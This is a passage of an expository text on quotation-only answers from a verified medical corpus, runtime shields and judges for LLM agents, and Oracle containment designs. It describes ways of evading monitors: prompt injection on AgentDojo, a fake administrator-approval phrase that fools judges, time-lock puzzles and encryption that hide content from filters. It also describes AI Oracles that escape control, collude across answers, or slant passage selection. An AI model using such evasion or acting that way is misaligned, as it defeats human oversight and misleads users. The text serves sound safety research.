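| Incorrect coreference: "it" now refers to something else | "Drug A lowers blood pressure. Drug B is an alternative. It is safe in pregnancy." | "Drug A lowers blood pressure. It is safe in pregnancy." | Drug A is safe in pregnancy |
| Incomplete coreference: "it" refers to nothing in the excerpt | "Drug B is an alternative to drug A. It is safe in pregnancy." | "It is safe in pregnancy." | Whichever drug the nurse asked about is safe |
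| Incorrect discourse: "therefore" joins the wrong statements | "A dry cough is common. Swelling of the throat is rare but can be fatal. Therefore, stop the drug at once." | "A dry cough is common. Therefore, stop the drug at once." | A cough is a reason to stop the drug |
| Incomplete discourse: "otherwise" has lost its condition | "Do not give drug A to children under 12. Otherwise, the dose is 10 mg." | "Otherwise, the dose is 10 mg." | A child of eight can have 10 mg |
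| Other misleading information | "In the trial, 90 of 100 patients on drug A recovered. So did 90 of 100 on a placebo." | "In the trial, 90 of 100 patients on drug A recovered." | Drug A cures nine patients in ten |

An excerpt with incorrect coreference or incorrect discourse is unsupported, because the formulary does not entail what the excerpt now states. Incomplete coreference and incomplete discourse leave the reader to fill a gap, perhaps wrongly. In the placebo example, the formulary fully supports the quoted sentence, which misleads only by what it leaves out. The 10 mg sentence misleads in the same way when a patient has renal impairment.

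To measure how common these failures are, Zhang and colleagues had 16 programs summarize each of 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Two annotators labeled each summary separately, then resolved their disagreements about coreference and discourse. A summary counted as misleading in some other way only if both annotators still thought it was. Of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator had labeled misleading, 79 met this standard.

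At least one failure appeared in 30.3% of the summaries, and some had more than one. Incomplete coreference was the most common, at 15.4%, followed by incomplete discourse at 10.7%, other misleading information at 4.9%, incorrect coreference at 3.9% and incorrect discourse at 1.1%.

Copying did prevent most outright falsehoods. Most failures of the copied summaries were gaps and ambiguities, while incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse together affected at most 5% of the summaries. An earlier study cited in the paper, using articles from the same collection, found that about 30% of summaries that models had worded themselves rather than copied were not entailed by the source.

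The rare falsehoods could still be serious. One article described an Indian army expedition to remove trash from Mount Everest and said that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the summit. A program that could cut within sentences joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash".

The program with the fewest failures copied the first three sentences of each article, which rarely depend on anything earlier. Programs that took sentences from the middle of an article failed more often. A question-answering system resembles those programs, because it takes whichever sentences match the question.

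These summarizers predate today's language models, and news differs from medical text. Zhang and colleagues also examined 23 summaries of biomedical papers and found nine coreference or discourse failures, so the problem is not limited to news.

A later study found far fewer failures, but it counted them differently. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions with exact quotations joined by a few words of its own. Only three of the 1,383 sampled citations failed to support any claim in their sentence, and all three quotations were out of context. One answer quoted a source as stating that the right to property in India is not a fundamental right. The source was a quiz that listed this statement for readers to judge correct or incorrect.

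That count includes only citations that support nothing in the sentence, so it leaves out most gaps and misleading omissions. It also counts each citation separately, while a summary with several sentences has several chances to fail. GPT-4 may well choose better excerpts than the older programs, but we can't tell from the two studies how much better.

These failures are hard to detect with software because each sentence, taken alone, is faithful to the source. Zhang and colleagues measured how well automatic scores correlated with the number of failure types that people found in each summary, where 1 is a perfect correlation. FactCC, which checks entailment sentence by sentence, reached 0.11, and the best existing measure reached 0.37. Their own program, ExtEval, looks for pronouns without a referent, linking words without a neighboring sentence, and differences in tone. It reached 0.54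 but caught only 28 of 60 incorrect coreferences.

### How readers judge quoted evidence

Quotations often leave the last step of reasoning to the reader, and nobody has approved the conclusion the reader draws. One question in the study by Worledge and colleagues was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer identified one director as Argentine and the other as British but did not say that their countries differed. Among 40 quoted answers that readers had rated less than fully useful, all to two-step questions like this one, 21 gave the premises but not the conclusion.

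In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested how well people draw such conclusions. Writers read stories of about 5,000 words, each with questions that had one right and one wrong answer. Each writer wrote an argument for an assigned answer and selected up to three short quotations to support it. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

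The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, not enough time to read the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges could click a quotation to see it in the story. The results varied with how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

| What the judges saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3% to 74.0% |
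| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

Quotations for both answers helped judges, and adding arguments gave no further help. Judges with quotations still chose the wrong answer in more than a quarter of cases, compared with half if they had guessed. Each additional quotation for an answer made judges 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. Some of those quotations may have been good evidence, so this doesn't prove that the number of quotations alone persuades people.

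The same group then let each side reply to the other in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges did about equally well with and without the arguments.

An assistant that answers only in quotations usually presents evidence for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared such one-sided advice with debate. Judges answering questions about a story were correct 74% of the time when they heard from one human adviser, who could quote from the story, and 84% of the time when two people argued for opposite answers. With AI systems in these roles, the difference disappeared: judges were correct 80% of the time with one adviser and 78% with a debate. The paper suggests this was partly because the AI debaters were much worse at finding useful quotations.

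*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges were wrong in 22% of cases with one adviser and 12% with a debate. Advisers assigned to defend the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and left out passages that refuted it. A search program can return equally one-sided quotations without any intent to mislead, because it fetches the sentences that most resemble the question.

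### How often readers check

A reader could catch a misleading excerpt by opening the source, but few do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how people used the references in AI assistants. ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Users were still highly satisfied, even with an assistant whose references were less accurate.

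People say they are more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. In interviews with eight users, participants preferred designs that showed excerpts from the source because these took less effort to check. One participant admitted skipping the sources when in a hurry.

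Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which was right for some and wrong for others. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Icons showing that the answer had sources made little difference to these ratings. Nobody could open a source in a screenshot, so the experiment measured only first impressions.

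Quotations make checking faster for people who attempt it. Worledge and colleagues timed annotators as they decided whether sources supported a sentence. Rewording the quotations, without adding or removing information, increased the time by more than 40%.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured whether people who check AI answers find the errors. They asked 162 people to judge answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, but the participants did not know this figure. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

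Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of error did. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the reported averages:

wrong answers accepted = (share of all answers accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

The last two columns of the table are calculated in this way.

| Shown with the answer | Time per judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
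|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | 2% |

Original text thus protected people from errors much better than an AI's explanation did. But people who saw paragraphs also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the evidence they needed. The participants' only job was to check answers, and Irons and colleagues excluded those who rarely opened the supporting text, so a nurse on a busy ward will probably catch fewer errors.

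### Remedies and their effect on the guarantee

A hospital can show more of the text around each quotation. Displaying a drug's whole entry, like citing it as a single block, lets the reader see the exception for renal impairment and what "it" and "therefore" refer to. The answer is still verbatim and exactly attributed, but it is longer.

Context helps readers less when they have to take an extra step to reach it. The judges in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues could click on any quotation to see it in context, but they still made many mistakes under time pressure. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people took 39% longer with the full article than with three paragraphs and were not significantly more accurate. The full article may have helped with answers that drew on several parts of it, though that difference was not significant either. Highlighting the matching sentence would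 save time, but it could also draw the nurse's attention to the 10 mg sentence and away from the exception.

Another remedy is to replace pronouns with the names they stand for. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program to do this, but it repaired only 16 of 28 incorrect coreferences. Language models do better. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite sentences from fact-checking articles so that each could stand alone. Two annotators examined 100 sentences rewritten by the largest Qwen model in the study, judged most of them self-contained and found no factual inconsistencies.

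Finding no errors in 100 sentences still allows for an error rate of up to about 3%, by the formula for error-free samples. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that models can subtly alter details. In their example, "He took office in 2019" becomes a sentence about Volodymyr Zelenskyy taking office in May 2019. The original sentence does not include the month, so a reader comparing only the two sentences cannot tell whether it came from the article or from the model's memory.

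If the system rewrites sentences as it answers, its answers are therefore no longer guaranteed to match the corpus word for word, and some will contain errors. The hospital can avoid this by rewriting the formulary in advance and having a pharmacist approve each new sentence. The 10 mg sentence could become "The usual dose of drug A is 10 mg for adults without renal impairment." Every answer would then be an exact quotation from the approved rewrite. This requires a second round of approval, which the hospital must repeat whenever the original changes.

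The hospital could also require the system to display exceptions. A pharmacist would link the 10 mg sentence to the 5 mg sentence, and the software would always show the two together. This keeps the text verbatim but doesn't help if the pharmacist overlooked an exception, such as one in a separate chapter on drug interactions.

Software could suggest links, but it would miss some. A program that searches for words such as "however" and "otherwise" would not connect the two sentences about the dose, because neither contains such a word. A language model might detect the exception, but the system would then rely on the model's judgments, some of which would be wrong. It is safest to have the pharmacist review the model's suggestions.

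Finally, a person could review every answer before the nurse sees it. The quotations would still be guaranteed exact, but catching misleading ones would depend on the reviewer's attention. In the study by Irons and colleagues, even people whose only task was to check answers missed about a fifth to a quarter of the wrong ones when they had the original text.

Professional reviewers do not always check closely either. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) tended to trust citations until something made them suspicious. An exact quotation from an approved formulary would give a reviewer little reason to be suspicious.

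Review before deployment is more dependable, because pharmacists can take their time and ask of each sentence whether it would mislead on its own. But if the system may combine any two of a handbook's 5,000 sentences in their original order, the number of possible two-sentence answers is

5,000 × 4,999 / 2 ≈ 12.5 million

Nobody can read every possible combination of quoted passages, and combining passages can make a word such as "it" seem to refer to the wrong drug. A hospital using such a system therefore has to limit each answer to one block of text that a pharmacist has approved as a whole. For a question about two drugs taken together, the system would need an approved block about taking both, or it would have to abstain.

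## Runtime shields that check outputs before release

A hospital that limits each answer to one approved block needs software to enforce the limit. A mask can do this token by token, but only with access to the model's scores. A runtime shield needs only the finished answer, so it also works with a model behind a commercial interface. It compares the answer with the approved blocks and shows the abstention notice if none matches.

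Shields can also enforce other rules, including rules about sequences of actions and about what a text means. The strength of the guarantee depends on the kind of rule.

### How a shield plans ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and it may try dangerous actions while it learns. Their running example is a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. With the valve open, 1 to 2 liters flow in per second, and up to 1 liter flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

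They build and use the shield in five steps:

1. An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".
2. Software turns the rule into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Its state records what matters about the past, such as how long the valve has been open, and it enters an error state as soon as the rule is broken.
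3. The engineer adds an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model of everything the tank might do after each action.
4. Software combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. The controller picks actions, and the environment picks any response that the abstraction allows. The software then finds the winning states, from which the controller can avoid the error state forever.
5. During operation, the shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to another winning state. Otherwise it blocks the action or replaces it with a safe one.

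In the example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. At 94 liters nothing has gone wrong yet, but three seconds of inflow at 2 liters per second could fill the tank to 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and blocks only actions that could lead to one. Both results assume that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 liters per second, the tank can overflow even though the shield works as designed.

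The shield also has to stay in place after training. If the controller receives the reward for the safe replacement, training does not teach it to stop proposing the unsafe action. Researchers still develop such shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes software that automatically generates the model of a simulated environment and computes the shield once, before training.

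For a verified corpus, the basic rule is much simpler because it applies to one answer at a time. Every answer must be an approved block or the abstention notice, and the shield can enforce this without a model of the environment. It needs to plan ahead only for rules that link several outputs. For instance, if the 10 mg sentence must always be followed by its exception, the shield has to confirm that it can show the exception before it releases the first sentence.

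### From controllers to language-model agents

Agents are language models that act through tools, for example by running code or sending money. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules about such actions. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the verified family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The transfer to the son goes through, but one to a new colleague named Bob needs the user's confirmation first. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action or have a language model re-examine the plan.

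In tests, the rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, with delays of milliseconds. These results require someone to have written a suitable rule for each hazard. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules for the robots, 95.6% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the hazards.

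A shield enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that writing the formal rules is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Requiring an answer to match an approved block avoids most of this difficulty, because the rule doesn't have to describe what the text means.

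*ShieldAgent* (2025) handles rules that are harder to check. It retrieves the rules relevant to an action, plans how to check them, and uses tools to determine whether each condition is true. This covers more kinds of policy than a simple lookup, but adds the risk that the shield gets a condition wrong.

### Which rules a shield can enforce exactly

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) sets out which rules a shield can enforce without error. Its central concept is the safety property, a rule for which every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterward. "Never transfer more than $500 a day" is a safety property because the transfer that exceeds the limit breaks the rule permanently. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later.

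Exact enforcement has two parts. The shield must let no violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and it must never alter a sequence of actions that complies with the rule. Ray proves that a shield of a certain type can do both if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property that permits at least one sequence of actions.
- A simple machine with finitely many states, some stored values and counters can recognize, from the actions so far, whether the rule is still intact.

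If both conditions hold, the shield simulates the machine and blocks any action that would break the rule. The payment example shows why the rule must be a safety property. The shield has to allow a payment because a confirmation may follow and satisfy the rule. But if the confirmation never comes, the shield has let a violation through and cannot reverse the payment.

A program could enforce this rule if it could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived. Text is easier to hold back than money, so a hospital's shield can wait for the complete answer before deciding whether to release it. The shield loses this advantage if the screen shows words as the model generates them, because the nurse may already have read half a block by the time the model departs from it.

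The theorem also assumes that the shield has correct answers to any question of fact in the rule. Ray illustrates this with an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

- Never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never let the day's transfers to one recipient exceed a cap.
- After the user revokes access, send nothing more.

A program can enforce the cap with one counter per recipient per day if it has a trustworthy clock. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a recipient $300 that day, the program allows another $200 but blocks $250. To enforce revocation, it only has to store whether the user has revoked access. For the email rule, a program can look up the recipient, but a judge has to decide whether the text contains personal information.

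In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern a text's form, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. A hospital might want both kinds.

| Rule | How the shield decides |
|---|---|
| The answer is an approved block | Compares it with the file |
| The cited passage exists | Looks up its identifier |
| The day's transfers stay under the cap | Adds up the amounts |
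| The email contains no personal information | Needs a judge |
| The advice is not harmful | Needs a judge |
| The approved block suits this patient | Needs a judge |

Even when a program can decide whether each rule is met, it can be hard to predict what a set of rules will do. Ray shows that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether the rules would ever block anything. A program can determine this for spending caps and revocation rules, though it may need a lot of computation.

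### What a judge misses and what it blocks

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% violate a rule. The judge misses 5% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the other outputs.

| | Violations | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Released | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The shield cuts the number of violations that reach users from 100 to 5, but it also blocks 198 good outputs, about two thirds of everything it blocks. Good outputs are so much more common than violations that even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. The shield reduces total harm only if a released violation is more than about twice as bad as a blocked good output (198 good outputs blocked / 95 violations blocked ≈ 2.1).

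Most judges give each output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the shield blocks. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more good outputs. Plotting the two error rates for every threshold gives a trade-off curve. For a single decision, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the rule that achieves the best possible curve with the information available. The rule blocks an output when the evidence would be sufficiently more likely if the output were a violation than if it were good.

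A judge that checks an agent's actions can be more accurate when it has more information, such as the source of an instruction. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases in which an agent proposed the same action after the same instruction. The instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted source in the other, so only the first was authorized. A judge given only the action cannot do better than chance. When the source was included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized case the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in every pair.

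Likewise, a judge given only the answer cannot assess whether the 10 mg sentence suits the nurse's patient. It also needs the question and the patient's details, and it must be capable enough to use them.

### Conformal calibration

A developer can choose the threshold so that the miss rate comes with a statistical guarantee. Ray uses conformal calibration, which works like this for a single decision:

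1. People collect n examples of violations, and the judge scores each one.
2. The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate δ, multiplies it by n + 1 and rounds down to a whole number k.
3. The threshold is the kth lowest score among the examples. The shield blocks every output that scores at least this high.

With 99 examples and δ = 5%, k is 5. If a new violation comes from the same mix as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking, so the chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest score is at most 5 in 100. Unlike the bound in *C-SafeGen*, which measures risk by the judge's own scores, this guarantee uses violations labeled by people, so it accounts for violations the judge misses.

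With only 18 examples, 19 × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so no threshold is low enough and the shield blocks everything. This satisfies the certificate, because a shield that releases nothing misses no violations. The certificate limits only missed violations, not how many good outputs the shield blocks.

A 5% target for one decision therefore requires at least 19 examples of violations. The simplest way to apply the same target to a session of 20 decisions is to divide it by 20, which raises the minimum to 399 examples. Developers can avoid this increase by calibrating on whole sessions, but then those sessions must be representative of later ones.

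Ray tried the method on 60 labeled actions, with these average results:

| Target miss rate | 3-billion judge: missed | 3-billion judge: good actions blocked | 7-billion judge: missed | 7-billion judge: good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 58% | 6.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 15% | 10.0% | 3% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 9% | 11.0% | 3% |

Both judges blocked everything at the strictest target because there were too few examples. At the 10% target, the better judge met the target and blocked few good actions, while the weaker one blocked more than half of them. The set is small, so the exact figures mean little.

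The results were worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Ray had 23 judges score 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The judges ranked an attack above a legitimate task in 66% to 86% of pairs, counting each tie as half, and larger models were not consistently better. They saw only the wording of each instruction, not its source, so they lacked information that a real shield might have.

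At a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything. At 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of attacks, with an upper confidence limit of 2.1%, but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks (95% interval 66% to 90%). At 20%, it missed 13.8% of attacks, which is within the target, but the upper limit was 26.4%. Across all judges and targets, 42 of 92 results likewise had a measured rate that met the target but an upper limit that did not.

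The guarantee also fails if attackers write text to fool the judge, because later violations then differ from the examples. Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. This trick doesn't work against an exact comparison with the corpus, because an answer with a false approval added no longer matches.

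### Blocking changes what an agent tries next

An agent that is blocked may give up or try something else. Ray shows why this matters with two imaginary systems that behave identically until a shield blocks them. One then stops safely, while the other may propose a new violation and so needs more blocking to stay safe. No one could tell the systems apart from records of their behavior without a shield.

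To measure the effect, Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Shield | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45, or 4.7% (3.6% to 6.3%) | 25.4% (22.7% to 28.3%) |
| 7-billion judge, high threshold | 12% | 30, or 3.2% (2.2% to 4.5%) | 24.3% (21.7% to 27.2%) |
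| 3-billion judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4, or 0.4% (0.2% to 1.1%) | 18.0% (15.7% to 20.6%) |

The stricter shield clearly reduced attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a shield, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter shield's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The two shields used different thresholds, so the results do not show that the smaller judge is better.

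Heavy blocking alone explains part of the reduction. If each attack depended on a single call, blocking calls at random at the same rates would have left about 14 of the 45 attacks. The judge left only 4, so its scores probably helped.

Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes with and without the stricter shield. In 34 cases, an attack succeeded only without the shield, and in 5 cases only with it. Ray takes these five as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. Some of the five may be ordinary variation between runs, because without a shield, 45 attacks succeeded on these episodes the first time and 38 the second.

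Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a shield blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in a narrow domain.

Repeated attempts also wear down a judge. If a judge misses 5% of violations independently each time, the chance that at least one of ten violations gets through is

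1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Repeated attempts do not weaken an exact comparison with the corpus, because unapproved text never matches. However, they may produce an approved block that fits the question poorly. A hospital can avoid this by showing the abstention notice after the first failure, but it will then decline some questions that a second attempt would have answered.

### Bounding the probability of off-topic text

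*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes VALID, a method that keeps a model on its subject without fixing its wording. This places it between exact comparison and a judge. VALID pairs a capable general model with a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain, such as medical answers.

The general model proposes an answer of N tokens. VALID divides the probability that the general model gave this answer by the probability that the guide gives it, and releases the answer only if the ratio is at most 2^(k × N). The developer sets k, and a lower value is stricter. If VALID rejects the answer, the general model tries again, up to T times in total, after which the system abstains. For any particular answer, this gives the bound

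P(answer | any prompt) ≤ 2^(k × N) × T × G(answer)

where G(answer) is the guide's probability. The bound holds because each attempt can release the answer only if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(k × N) × G(answer), and there are at most T attempts. The guide never sees the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise the bound.

Suppose the guide gives each token of a ten-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and one attempt, the system produces that answer with a probability of at most 2^20 × 0.01^10, or about one in 100 trillion. Even if a hostile prompt made the general model almost certain to propose the answer, VALID would reject it because the ratio would be enormous.

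Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, using answers about other subjects as the forbidden text. The general model alone scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When they required that no forbidden answer in the test set have a probability above one in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. With a limit of one in 10 billion, it fell to 47.7%. The scores fell because VALID rejected correct answers.

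The certificate bounds the probability of each forbidden answer separately, but not the probability of producing any forbidden answer at all. If a million off-topic answers each had a bound of one in 100,000, the bounds would add up to 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the full sum is impossible to compute in practice, so they certify only the worst case in a finite test set.

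An answer can also be on topic and wrong. In one of their examples, a tax assistant could reply "Once a year." when asked how often to shower, because the guide checks only the reply. They also warn that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a guide trained on the formulary might accept "Reduce the dose to 50 mg in renal impairment." almost as readily as the correct dose.

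Exact comparison with the corpus can be seen as an extreme version of this method. If the guide assigns zero probability to every text outside the corpus, the bounds for those texts are all zero, and so is their sum.

### Limits on what filters can detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some harmful behavior escapes every efficient external filter. Their main result, on filters that check prompts, uses time-lock puzzles, messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. The model takes the time to open it and follows the instruction, but a much faster filter cannot open it, so the prompt looks innocent.

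The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the puzzle among them. The speed assumption is realistic, because if a trustworthy filter were as powerful as the model, a developer could use the filter instead.

A second theorem concerns filters that check outputs. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another model and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and also that neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm directly.

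Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, attackers used one to steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. They conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe. The theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but do not show how often a given filter fails on a given model.

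Simpler methods can also defeat a judge. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can ask a model to encrypt its answer so the judge cannot interpret it. They also show that harmless outputs can combine into harmful ones, so checking each output separately is not always enough.

A shield that compares answers with an approved list does not need to detect harm in new text. It blocks an encrypted answer because the encrypted text is not on the list. The pharmacist judged the approved text in advance and could take as long as necessary. However, the list does not settle whether an approved passage suits the question.

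### Why a finite list escapes, and at what price

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, ask whether a program can learn to produce safe text from examples. They model this as a game in which an adversary secretly chooses two infinite sets of texts, one valid and one harmful, which may overlap. The adversary reveals labeled examples one at a time. After some finite number of mistakes, the program must always produce new texts that are valid and not harmful. If only finitely many such texts exist, it must abstain.

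Earlier work showed that a program can always succeed at this game when there is no harmful set. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no program can succeed in every case once a harmful set is added. They show that such a program could also identify exactly which set the examples come from, a problem known to be impossible.

Identifying a set from examples is hard mainly because the examples may also fit a larger set that contains it. A safe generator would resolve this. Given one set as valid and another as harmful, the generator can find safe texts only if the first set contains something that the second does not. Testing pairs of sets this way would make it possible to put smaller sets before the larger sets that contain them, and eventually identify the right one.

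The theorem is about the worst case. Safe generation is possible if, for example, every valid set the adversary might choose contains infinitely many texts outside every possible harmful set. The theorem does not give an error rate for real language models, which do not face an adversary choosing from arbitrary infinite sets.

The theorem does not apply to a finite approved list, because the program does not have to learn what is safe or produce anything new. The hospital gives the program all 5,000 approved sentences, and it may repeat them indefinitely. In the game, if the set of safe texts were finite, the program would eventually run out of new ones and have to abstain.

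If a shield releases only verified answers, people must approve every answer in advance, and the system can never compose one for a case they did not foresee. The shield has to block even a correct answer that the model worked out by combining two approved entries.

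## Influence through the choice of passages

A shield can restrict a system to approved passages, but the system still decides which of them to show and in what order. In the cases so far, bad choices were accidents, such as an excerpt that lost its context. A system with aims its users do not share could make bad choices on purpose. For example, a hospital's system might have learned in training to favor one manufacturer's drugs. It could not invent a benefit, but it could answer questions about those drugs with passages on their benefits, and questions about rival drugs with passages on their side effects.

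### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied an extreme version of this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their Oracle can act only by answering questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns the highest possible reward by escaping human control, and that at least one answer it could write would eventually lead to its release. Under these assumptions, an Oracle that can write anything will write such an answer.

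Their low-bandwidth Oracle can only pick an answer from a list that people have drawn up. In the extreme case the list contains just "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. If nothing on the list leads to escape, the Oracle earns most by answering the question well. Suppose the list names 26 companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. People read the answer, wait a week, rank the companies and pay the reward

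R = (number of answers on the list − rank of the chosen company) / (number of answers on the list − 1)

Naming the best company earns 1, and naming the worst earns 0.

This argument assumes that the list contains no dangerous answer and that the reward is episodic, meaning the Oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its current answer. Without an episodic reward, it could give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. Two Oracles could do the same by cooperating. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check the answer only when they have both halves, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise checking and rewarding each answer before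 asking for the next.

In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, a reader objected that this simply assumes the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that the designers choose the reward, so they can make it episodic and train the Oracle accordingly. But a trained model may still end up with aims that differ from its reward.

A verified corpus resembles the list, because the system cannot tailor the wording of its answers to the reader. (This advantage disappears if the same model drafted the corpus.) But the corpus does contain answers that are dangerous for some patients, such as the 10 mg sentence for someone with renal impairment.

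### Predictions that make themselves true

Limiting an Oracle to a short list of answers does not stop it from influencing what it predicts. If investors buy the shares it names, their price rises, and the answer becomes right because people believed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer stays the same whether or not the Oracle answers.

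Their other design, the counterfactual Oracle, removes the incentive to influence events. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. Only these hidden answers earn a reward. Otherwise, the episode ends with no reward before anyone reads the answer, so the reader's reaction cannot affect the Oracle's reward. Its answers can be any length, unlike the low-bandwidth Oracle's, but people can only ask questions whose answers the automatic process can check.

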